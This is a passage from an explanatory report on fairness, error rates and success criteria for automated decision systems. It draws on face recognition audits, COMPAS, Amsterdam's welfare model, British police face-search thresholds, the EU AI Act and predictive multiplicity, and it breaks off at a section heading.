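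Some outcomes are missing only because not enough time has passed. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, predicts whether someone will reoffend within five years of release. A person who returns to prison after one year gets a label straight away, but a person who stays out gets one only after five. Singh and Castillo wanted to test their models on people released in 2019, so they could train on complete results only for people released from 2010 to 2014. From the 2015 to 2018 releases, they included 1,958 people who had reoffended and nobody who hadn't.

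As a result, about 55 percent of the people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019. One type of model wrongly flagged 26 percent of non-reoffenders in the training data and 43 percent in the test data. The missing non-reoffenders may explain part of that increase, although models usually do worse on new cases. Leaving out the incomplete years made the models less accurate. Anyone who builds such a tool will face the same choice between using older data and using data with too many reoffenders.

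### Face analysis, from 2018 to 2026

Face analysis has the longest public record of tests for accuracy gaps between groups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels. The table gives the error rates, in percent, from April and May 2017.

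| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but accounted for more than 60 percent of each product's errors. Results broken down only by skin type would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++'s error rate of 16.5 percent for darker-skinned people, for example, combines one of its best results, for men, with its worst, for women. Poor pictures from some countries couldn't fully explain the pattern, because it also held among the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality. Gaps in the training data are a plausible cause, but the companies didn't disclose what data they had used, so the study couldn't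 confirm it.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. Public testing seems to have worked, at least for the task tested. *Saving Face* (2020) found very small gaps in gender classification at Microsoft and Amazon but large ones in other tasks, and suggested that companies may fix only what outsiders audit.

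More recent tests mostly concern a different task, face recognition, in which a system judges whether two images show the same person. It makes a false match when it judges two different people to be the same. The results depend heavily on the system and the images. Geradts tested eight systems on computer-generated faces and found negligible differences between groups on passport photos. On security-camera stills and video, the systems made false matches two to three times as often as average when comparing people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, but hardly ever when comparing Europeans. Newer systems were more accurate but no fairer. Tests on real faces showed bias in the same direction.

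These differences matter in court, where experts may report how many times more likely a similarity score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts converted scores into these ratios with a single formula for everyone, which overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for Europeans. The extremes differed by a factor of about five.

False match rates can differ between groups even when image quality is high, and too few examples of a group in the training data can be a cause, according to *FRTE Demographics*, from the face recognition testing programme of NIST, the US standards agency. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports results for one algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35 with others born in the same country. It made about one false match in 24,000 comparisons for men from Poland and one in 1,550 for men from Ghana. This doesn't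 contradict Geradts's passport result, because NIST used real photographs and a far stricter threshold. At that threshold, small differences between groups in the highest scores can produce large ratios between their false match rates.

Some systems do much better. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an Idemia algorithm that the British government plans to use for a national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm found every true match and made no false ones in any group, over a range of thresholds. An older algorithm from Cognitec, which police were already using, showed significant differences between groups. The Idemia algorithm could still have a low error rate in use, but its test result suggests that large gaps between groups are avoidable under some conditions.

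Other kinds of model can have different biases. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested small open models that accept both images and text. On one benchmark, five of the eight usable models made the most errors on white faces. Some poor models also looked fair because they were almost equally bad for everyone, so a small gap between groups means little without the error rates.

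### Filling the gaps

When a model has been trained on too few people from a group, the most direct remedy is to collect more data on that group. For an audit, Singh, Xia and colleagues recommend taking more cases from the group in which the measure varies more, rather than always taking equal numbers from each. But extra data can't supply outcomes that the system's own decisions prevent anyone from seeing. To learn those outcomes, a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses, and the agency would have to review some claims at random.

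Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, can avoid some of the cost and most of the intrusion of collecting real ones. But a generator can produce less variety for some groups than for others. Geradts had to discard 70 percent of the West African faces from one image generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. Faces that look too alike raise the false match rate, so the generator accounted for part of the measured bias. With a second generator, the effect was about half as large. Geradts concludes that synthetic faces can show the direction of a bias but not its exact size.

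Synthetic images may be more useful for adjusting a system. Geradts used synthetic camera stills to set the formula for reporting evidence, and the formula worked almost as well on real surveillance images as one based on those images. However, the real images showed only 130 people, most of them Croatian, so the test couldn't establish whether the method works for the groups with the least data.

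A system can also withhold predictions for cases unlike its training data. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of poses, lighting and image quality within which face recognition should work, and advises operators to keep unusual inputs out. In one of his examples, a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against a different person, an error the system would have avoided by not scoring the image.

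The refusals may fall mainly on people who are already poorly covered by the data. If the agency's model left 5 percent of group A's claims and 30 percent of group B's unscored, 1,000 claims would go to staff, 600 of them from group B. Staff can review only 700, and if they treated a refusal as grounds for suspicion, group B would again face more checks. The agency would need to publish refusal rates by group and handle these claims fairly. This safeguard also cannot detect a missing variable, because a claim may look ordinary in everything the agency records.

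### The privacy cost

Better coverage requires holding more information about people, some of whom have good reasons to stay out of a database. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of American police departments that found officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face searches on them. A group can therefore be underrepresented in the data used to build or test a system and still often be targeted with it. Adding photographs of that group might reduce false matches for its members, but it would also help improve a tool that police use on them disproportionately.

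Geradts notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and make them as representative as possible, but European data protection law requires a specific legal basis for using biometric data to identify people. *Gender Shades* could use published photographs of politicians, but comparable public data exist for few benefit claimants.

The case for collecting more sensitive data is strongest for a test sample. An auditor can calculate how many people the sample needs, ask for their consent, and keep the data away from the staff who make decisions. Training sets usually have to be much larger, and developers have more reason to keep them. Some improvements need no new sensitive data. Geradts rescaled each similarity score by comparing the image with a fixed set of 600 synthetic faces, without recording anyone's ancestry. On synthetic video,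 this reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates from 33 to 12. It didn't narrow the gap between women and men, a failure that can be detected only if the test records gender.

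## Systems built without an agreed measure of success

Even after Geradts's rescaling, the highest false match rate was 12 times the lowest. Someone has to set a limit before anyone can judge whether that is good enough. A success criterion is a measure and a required level, fixed in advance, that an organisation uses to judge whether a system is fit for use. A project that starts with only an aim, such as "reduce fraud", will still end up with measures and levels, because nobody can train or use a model without them. But different people may choose them at different times, for reasons that have little to do with the aim.

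### From an aim to a threshold

Suppose a minister tells the invented benefits agency to reduce fraud. The data team has records of overpayments but not of fraud, so it uses overpayments as the label. A programmer trains the model with cross-entropy, a common default, which penalises a score of 0.9 on a correct claim as much as a score of 0.1 on an overpaid one. An analyst picks the metric used to compare finished models. The head of the review team sets the threshold so that staff receive 700 claims a year. All of these people are interpreting the minister's order, and the minister may never hear about any of their choices.

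The choice of metric alone can decide which model the agency buys. Accuracy, the share of claims a model classifies correctly, would be a poor one, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 90 percent of the time. More sensible metrics can still disagree:

| Result of 700 reviews | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 210 | 140 |
| Average overpayment | £150 | £400 |
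| Money identified | £31,500 | £56,000 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 490 | 560 |

The goal "reduce fraud" doesn't determine which model is better, because Model 2 identifies more overpaid money, while Model 1 finds a larger number of overpayments and flags fewer people whose claims are correct.

The threshold can come from the costs of errors instead of the number of staff. Let q be the probability that a claim is overpaid, C_FP the cost of a false positive (reviewing a correct claim) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (missing an overpaid one). Reviewing the claim has an expected error cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has one of q × C_FN. Reviewing is cheaper when

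(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN,

which rearranges to

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the agency should act on scores above 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a miss, it should accuse someone only when the score is above 0.9. A needless routine review does less harm. If it costs £50 in staff time and trouble for the claimant, and a missed overpayment costs £200, the agency should review claims that score above 0.2. The same score can therefore justify a letter asking for documents but not a decision to stop someone's payments.

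By the same rule, a threshold of t implies that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as costly as a miss. If the agency has staff for 700 reviews and the last claim to make the list has a 25 percent chance of being overpaid, the agency is acting as though a needless review were a third as costly as a miss. If managers think the true ratio is lower, they have a case for hiring more reviewers, but if they think it is higher, staff should do fewer reviews.

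An agency that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low, because claimants bear much of the harm of a false positive. The rule also fails if the scores aren't true probabilities. If Amsterdam's scores were, its threshold of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is 1.3 times as bad as a miss. But about half of its training cases were positive, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only 7 percent of applications. If 7 percent of live applications deserved investigation, and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of only about 9 percent, and the threshold would imply that a needless investigation is a tenth as bad as a miss. To keep the original ratio, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

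### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The cost rule adds up errors across everyone, regardless of who suffers them. A dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, showed how hard it is to add a fairness requirement. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people with a new charge, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk.

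Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. Among the defendants COMPAS had flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. The share of flags that are correct is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. ProPublica and Northpointe were both correct about their figures.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 why such results can occur together. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, the share who truly have the outcome. The system correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

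FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The recorded reoffending rate in Broward County was about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With those rates and the other published figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 45 and 23 percent, as ProPublica had found.

The benefits agency would face the same conflict if an audit found overpayments in 10 percent of group A's claims and 20 percent of group B's. Suppose that in each group its model finds 60 percent of the overpayments and half its flags are right. Per 1,000 claims in group A, it correctly flags 60 of the 100 overpaid claims and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 correct ones, a false positive rate of 6.7 percent. In group B, it correctly flags 120 of 200 and wrongly flags 120 of 800, a rate of 15 percent. No adjustment can make the two false positive rates equal while the PPV and the false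 negative rate stay at the same values in both groups.

The theorem still leaves the agency several options. It could equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. With a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in each group, 40 percent of group A's flags and 60 percent of group B's would be correct. Or it could hold the false positive rate at 6.7 percent and the PPV at 50 percent in both groups, but the model would then miss 73 percent of group B's overpayments. A better model would wrongly flag far fewer people in both groups. If 80 percent of flags were correct and the model still found 60 percent of overpayments, the false positive rate would fall to 1.7 percent for group A and 3.8 percent for group B, though group B's rate would still be 2.25 times group A's.

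The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Uneven detection could explain part of the gap in recorded reoffending in Broward County. If so, better labels might shrink the conflict.

Equalising error rates also has a disadvantage. To make the two groups' false positive rates equal, the agency would have to raise the threshold for group B or lower it for group A. It would then treat two claims with the same risk differently because of the claimants' group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that forcing error rates to match can harm the groups it is meant to protect. No formula can determine which outcome to accept, so someone with the authority to decide has to do so, preferably before seeing which choice makes the model look better.

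### Amsterdam's choice

Amsterdam did choose a fairness measure for Smart Check, its welfare model. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version, before the city corrected it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
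| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't deserve investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong. The city picked the measure in the third row, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the share of wrong flags was a better measure of efficiency than of harm to vulnerable groups.

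An agency can calculate the false positive share from the cases it investigates and the size of each group, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged people did nothing wrong. But equal shares can hide a difference in how often each group's innocent members are flagged. The figures in the table imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15 percent, the system would still have flagged 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 28 percent of the Dutch ones.

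Reweighting the training data nearly closed the gap the city was measuring. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also widened the gap in the share of wrong flags, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The first side effect wasn't mathematically guaranteed, although Lighthouse Reports describes it that way. Chouldechova's identity rules out full equality on all the measures when base rates differ, but a model that starts out unequal on several of them can improve on more than one. The city hadn't checked its results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised it informally, had warned that balancing one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

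The City of Amsterdam promised in the public register to decide after the 2023 pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. It judged the pilot on two questions, whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it detected faulty applications better and more fairly than caseworkers. Neither question included a number, such as the largest acceptable gap between men and women.

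Accounts also differ on whether the pilot could have answered the second question. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city had to rely on older figures for caseworkers, and a change in who applied could have affected the comparison.

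When the model flagged too many people and the bias reversed, the team disagreed about what to do. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted around 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he would have found it very difficult to justify after it had shown enormous bias. His decision was reasonable, since the model had failed on both of the city's own questions, but it returned applicants to a manual process that was also biased. If the city had agreed on a limit on bias for both the model and the caseworkers, it would have had to address the bias in the manual process too.

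The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city had expected it to save €2.4 million a year and to leave up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates applied a different test, objecting in 2022 that an experiment on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The objection has some force, because at that rate a model that caught 60 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the rest would still be wrong in nearly three out of four flags. The two sides were also counting different things, since the city was looking for serious errors as well as fraud.

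### The threshold for British police face searches

In Britain, the dispute was over the threshold for a match in a police facial-recognition system. Police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The system returns a list of possible matches, and a higher threshold removes more of the false ones but also more of the true ones.

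The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off. The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 images, with equal numbers from six combinations of ethnicity and gender. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The last seven columns give the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one wrong person above the threshold.

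| Threshold | True match found | False match: all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
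| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women were about a hundred times as likely to return a wrong person as searches for white women. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the system found the true match for 97.9 percent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of white volunteers and only 86.9 percent of Black volunteers. The threshold also affects who is harmed. A false match can make someone in the database a suspect, while a missed match mainly harms victims of crimes that police then fail to solve.

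According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council and the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, refused to say what threshold police now use.

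The fall from 56 to 14 percent includes both correct and incorrect potential matches. Some of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. Others were probably correct, because security camera pictures tend to score lower than the test's mostly clear photographs, so a high threshold removes more true matches in practice than it did in the test. To weigh the loss, the council would have needed to know how many leads at each threshold pointed to the right person, a figure Wilding and Boffey do not mention.

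The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds more than 99 percent of true matches. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the face-recognition vendor CaraComp's account of an official inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. That percentage also suggests that police have not returned to the higher threshold.

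A low threshold could still be justified if officers reliably rejected false matches, because each one would then do little harm. The government relies on this argument. Trained users and investigators must check every potential match and look for other evidence, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate found a year later that some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

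Who ends up on the lists depends on who is in the search pictures as well as on the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the effect, at a threshold of 0.70, of matching the people in the search pictures to arrest figures instead of spreading them evenly across the six groups. The share of top false matches who were Black women would fall from 37 to 9 percent, and the share who were white men would rise from 4 to 29 percent. Anyone setting a limit on false matches therefore has to specify whether it applies to each search or to each group's share of the people wrongly listed.

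It was also unclear who had the authority to choose the threshold. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and the chiefs' council and individual forces consider the effects on equality. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their threshold and the evidence behind it.

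### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also sets no figure for accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't define accuracy. High-risk uses include decisions about access to essential public services, so the requirement would probably apply to a system like the invented agency's.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the level of accuracy the Act requires depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission has told the bodies drafting technical standards to read "accuracy" as the ability to perform the task the system was designed for, not merely as the share of correct predictions. A skin cancer detector might therefore need a low false negative rate, while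 a tool for screening job applications might need to avoid disadvantaging protected groups. Providers must tell the organisations that use their systems which metrics they tested and what level of accuracy to expect, including, where appropriate, the performance for specific people.

This flexibility is sensible, because no single figure could suit both a cancer detector and a hiring tool. But it lets a provider choose the measure on which its product looks best, at least until standards narrow the choice. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards, and a company that follows the finished versions will be presumed to comply with the law. They planned to publish in 2025, but by the time Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, the expected date had slipped to the second half of 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties as well. An international standard from 2022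 already covers how to assess classification models, though the new work will replace it.

Standards may not settle the hardest part of defining success, because a product either meets a standard or doesn't, while protecting fundamental rights usually means weighing a particular harm against a particular benefit. A standard can specify how to calculate a false positive rate, but it is much less suited to setting how many innocent claimants a benefits agency may investigate to find one overpayment.

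### What an agreed criterion contains

The agency could write its own criterion before training a model. It might look like this:

| Part | The agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of reviewed claims that prove to be overpaid |
| Level | At least 20 percent, twice what random selection finds |
| Groups | Neither group's share of needlessly reviewed claims may exceed 1.5 times the other's |
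| Comparison | Caseworkers picking the same number of claims from the same random sample |
| Decision-maker | The director of benefits, who doesn't manage the project |
| Condition for stopping | Fewer than 15 percent of reviews find an overpayment in any quarter, or the group limit is broken |

The group limit uses Amsterdam's false positive share because staff can calculate it from their own records. Last year they needlessly reviewed 4.5 percent of group A's claims and 13.5 percent of group B's, so the existing process would not meet the limit. The agency would have to fix that process whether or not it bought a model.

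The threshold for stopping the model has to allow for chance. Staff complete 700 reviews a year, or 175 a quarter. At that volume, a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would fall below 15 percent in about 5 quarters out of 100, while a model no better than random selection would do so in about 99. A higher threshold would catch a declining model sooner but would stop good ones more often. The AI Act requires people to be able to stop a high-risk system, but they also need a criterion for deciding when to stop it.

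Setting success criteria early can lock in the wrong ones, because nobody knows at the start of a project which harms will appear. Staff who must meet a target may neglect whatever it leaves out. Amsterdam concentrated on nationality and missed the effect on parents. A rigid rule can also end a project over a fault that is easy to repair, and Lighthouse Reports sees Amsterdam's low threshold as such a rule.

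The agency can reduce this risk by allowing revisions under separate rules. The director could add a group or change a limit, but would have to publish the reason and test the model on new cases, to avoid fitting the criterion to results already seen. If the model flagged too many people, the agency could let staff adjust the threshold once and repeat the test, but require them to stop if they couldn't explain a difference between groups. British police chiefs might still have lowered their threshold under such rules, but they would have had to show how many correct leads they were recovering and how many more innocent people they were willing to list in exchange.

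## Choosing one model from many that score equally well

Suppose the benefits agency trains a model that meets every part of its success criterion. Training usually involves random numbers, which the program generates from a starting value called the seed. An engineer changes the seed, trains again on the same data and gets another model that is just as accurate but flags some different people. A claimant with a correct claim may face a review under one model but not the other. Because the models are equally accurate, the agency can't use accuracy to justify the difference.

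This is predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform equally well overall make different predictions for the same person. It gives the claimant grounds for complaint. It also lets the agency look among the equally good models for one with another advantage, such as smaller differences between groups. Both points matter more when the choice of model would change more people's results.

### How far equally accurate models can differ

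The Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance lies within a small margin of the best one found. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Formally,

R = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}.

H is the collection of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. L(h) is the share of cases that model h gets wrong on a given dataset, h* is the model with the fewest errors, and ε is the margin by which a model's error rate may exceed that of h*. If the best model is 90 percent accurate and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in H that is at least 89 percent accurate. Someone has to choose ε, and if it is large, the set will include models that the agency would have good reason to reject.

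When the answer is yes or no, two models disagree about a case only if exactly one of them is wrong. So

disagreement = error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 − 2 × share of cases both get wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two models disagree. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of cases. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes, and they disagree on 10 + 10 = 20 percent of cases if their mistakes don't overlap at all.

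Even the rate of disagreement can mislead if the models flag few cases. Suppose two models each choose 700 of the agency's 10,000 claims for review, each finds 210 overpayments, and no claim appears on both lists. The models disagree about only 1,400 claims, or 14 percent, yet everyone who faces a review under one model would have escaped it under the other.

### Equal on the ordinary test, different under stress

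Some differences between models appear only on unusual data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training process as underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-back data. Nothing in the training process favors one of these models over another, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the builders get.

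One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts look the same in both cases, but at the peak about 30 percent of the population is infectious in the first case and about 5 percent in the second.

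The same thing happens in much larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, identical except for the seed, and 30 versions of a larger model that differed only in the seed and starting values of the final stage of training. They then ran stress tests on all of them, which check how a model behaves on specially chosen or altered inputs. The table shows average accuracy in percent, plus or minus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the versions differed.

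| Test images | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The choice of seed hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, but the spread among the smaller models was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 10 percentage points apart. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. The larger model was much more accurate on altered images, but its versions still varied far more on them than on ordinary ones.

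D'Amour and colleagues retrained several versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing of records and the choice of tests partly reflect hospital routines, such as morning ward rounds, which differ between hospitals. The models' performance fell by varying amounts. Two models that differed only in their random seeds changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients.

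Underspecification differs from a fault that every retrained model would share. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so changing the seed wouldn't have helped. When the problem is underspecification, builders may be able to train a better model that scores the same on the ordinary test. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on that test. Builders can therefore add requirements, but they have to know which ones matter and test for them.

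### Measuring the conflict over one person

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a measure of how much the choice of model matters to a particular person. Take a set of similarly accurate models and count how many would flag the person and how many wouldn't. The conflict ratio is the smaller of the two counts divided by the number of models:

conflict ratio = min(votes to flag, votes not to flag) / number of models.

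If 150 of 200 models flag a claimant and 50 don't, the ratio is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Two different models picked at random from the 200 would agree about this claimant 62 percent of the time. An agency can calculate the ratio for new claims because it doesn't need to know the true answer. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that the ratio could help companies meet the AI Act's requirement for information about how a system performs for specific people, although the Act doesn't mention the ratio.

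Builders can rarely list a whole Rashomon set, so they have to approximate it:

1. Train the best model they can, and choose how much less accurate the others may be.
2. Draw a new training set at random from the original cases, putting each case back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a model on the new set with randomly chosen settings and a new seed.
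4. Repeat this many times and discard any model that isn't accurate enough.
5. Run the remaining models on each person's case and count the votes.

Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying only the settings and the seed, without resampling, understates disagreement. In one experiment, they generated artificial data in which half the cases had labels no more predictable than a coin toss, so those cases should have had a conflict ratio of 0.5. Training 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases revealed far less conflict than that. Training 200 trees, each on a resample of 800 cases, came much closer. Resampling also revealed more conflict in nearly all of their experiments on real data with five types of model.

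A few hundred models may be enough to find most of the disagreement. For one simple kind of decision tree, an existing algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. On the COMPAS reoffending data, it found more than 2 million trees, and for 52 percent of the people, at least one tree gave a different prediction from the others. The resampling method found such differences for 48 percent of the people with only 500 trees.

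These percentages need careful reading, because one differing prediction among 2 million trees is weak evidence that a person's result is arbitrary. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also count the people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.4. Their main experiments, which used decision trees, also accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which was about 78 percent accurate. A person who would have had a better result only from a 68 percent accurate model has a much weaker complaint. For some other types of model, they used a margin of 2 points.

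### Less disagreement than expected in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo looked for the same problem in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, and found much less of it. Their models are scoring rules that give a prisoner a whole number of points for each of up to 43 facts, such as drug dependence or lack of family support, and predict reoffending if the total passes a threshold. No rule can give points for making progress in rehabilitation.

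The researchers first searched for accurate rules using ten different seeds, then searched around each result for rules whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Allowing a margin of 1 percentage point, they collected 78 rules. On average, a pair of these rules made the same prediction for 91 percent of the people released in 2019. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent.

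Many of the rules gave very different numbers of points for the same fact, but they mostly made the same predictions and the same mistakes. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold. The high agreement did not result from the rules flagging few people, because accurate rules of this type flagged more than half of the people in the test.

Singh and Castillo also proved a lower bound on the average agreement between pairs of models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, they disagree with the K − r that are right, which makes r × (K − r) disagreeing pairs. Average agreement is therefore lowest when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, so that about the same number of models is wrong about each person. Agreement rises when the models tend to be wrong about the same people. For two models that are 90 percent accurate, the bound is 80 percent. For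 78 models that are 65 percent accurate, roughly the accuracy the first search achieved on the test data, it is about 54 percent, far below the observed 91 percent.

Earlier studies on benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, often found much more conflict. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may explain part of the difference. The earlier studies accepted any model that was accurate enough, while theirs also required small gaps between groups and points that never penalised progress. Fewer models meet all three conditions, and those that do may be more alike.

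The method may also have overstated agreement. All 78 rules came from the same training data, and Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments suggest that resampling that data would have revealed more disagreement. The search ran out of time before proving it had found the best rules, and it covered only one type of model in one prison system. Singh and Castillo point out that another equally good rule might still change the result for someone about whom all 78 agreed.

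An average agreement of 91 percent can still include substantial conflict about some people. If the rules all agree about 70 percent of people, two randomly chosen rules must agree only about 70 percent of the time about the remaining 30 percent. That is nearly as much conflict as if the rules split four to one over each of those people. In the 2019 group, there would be more than 550 of them.

### Ways to settle a conflict

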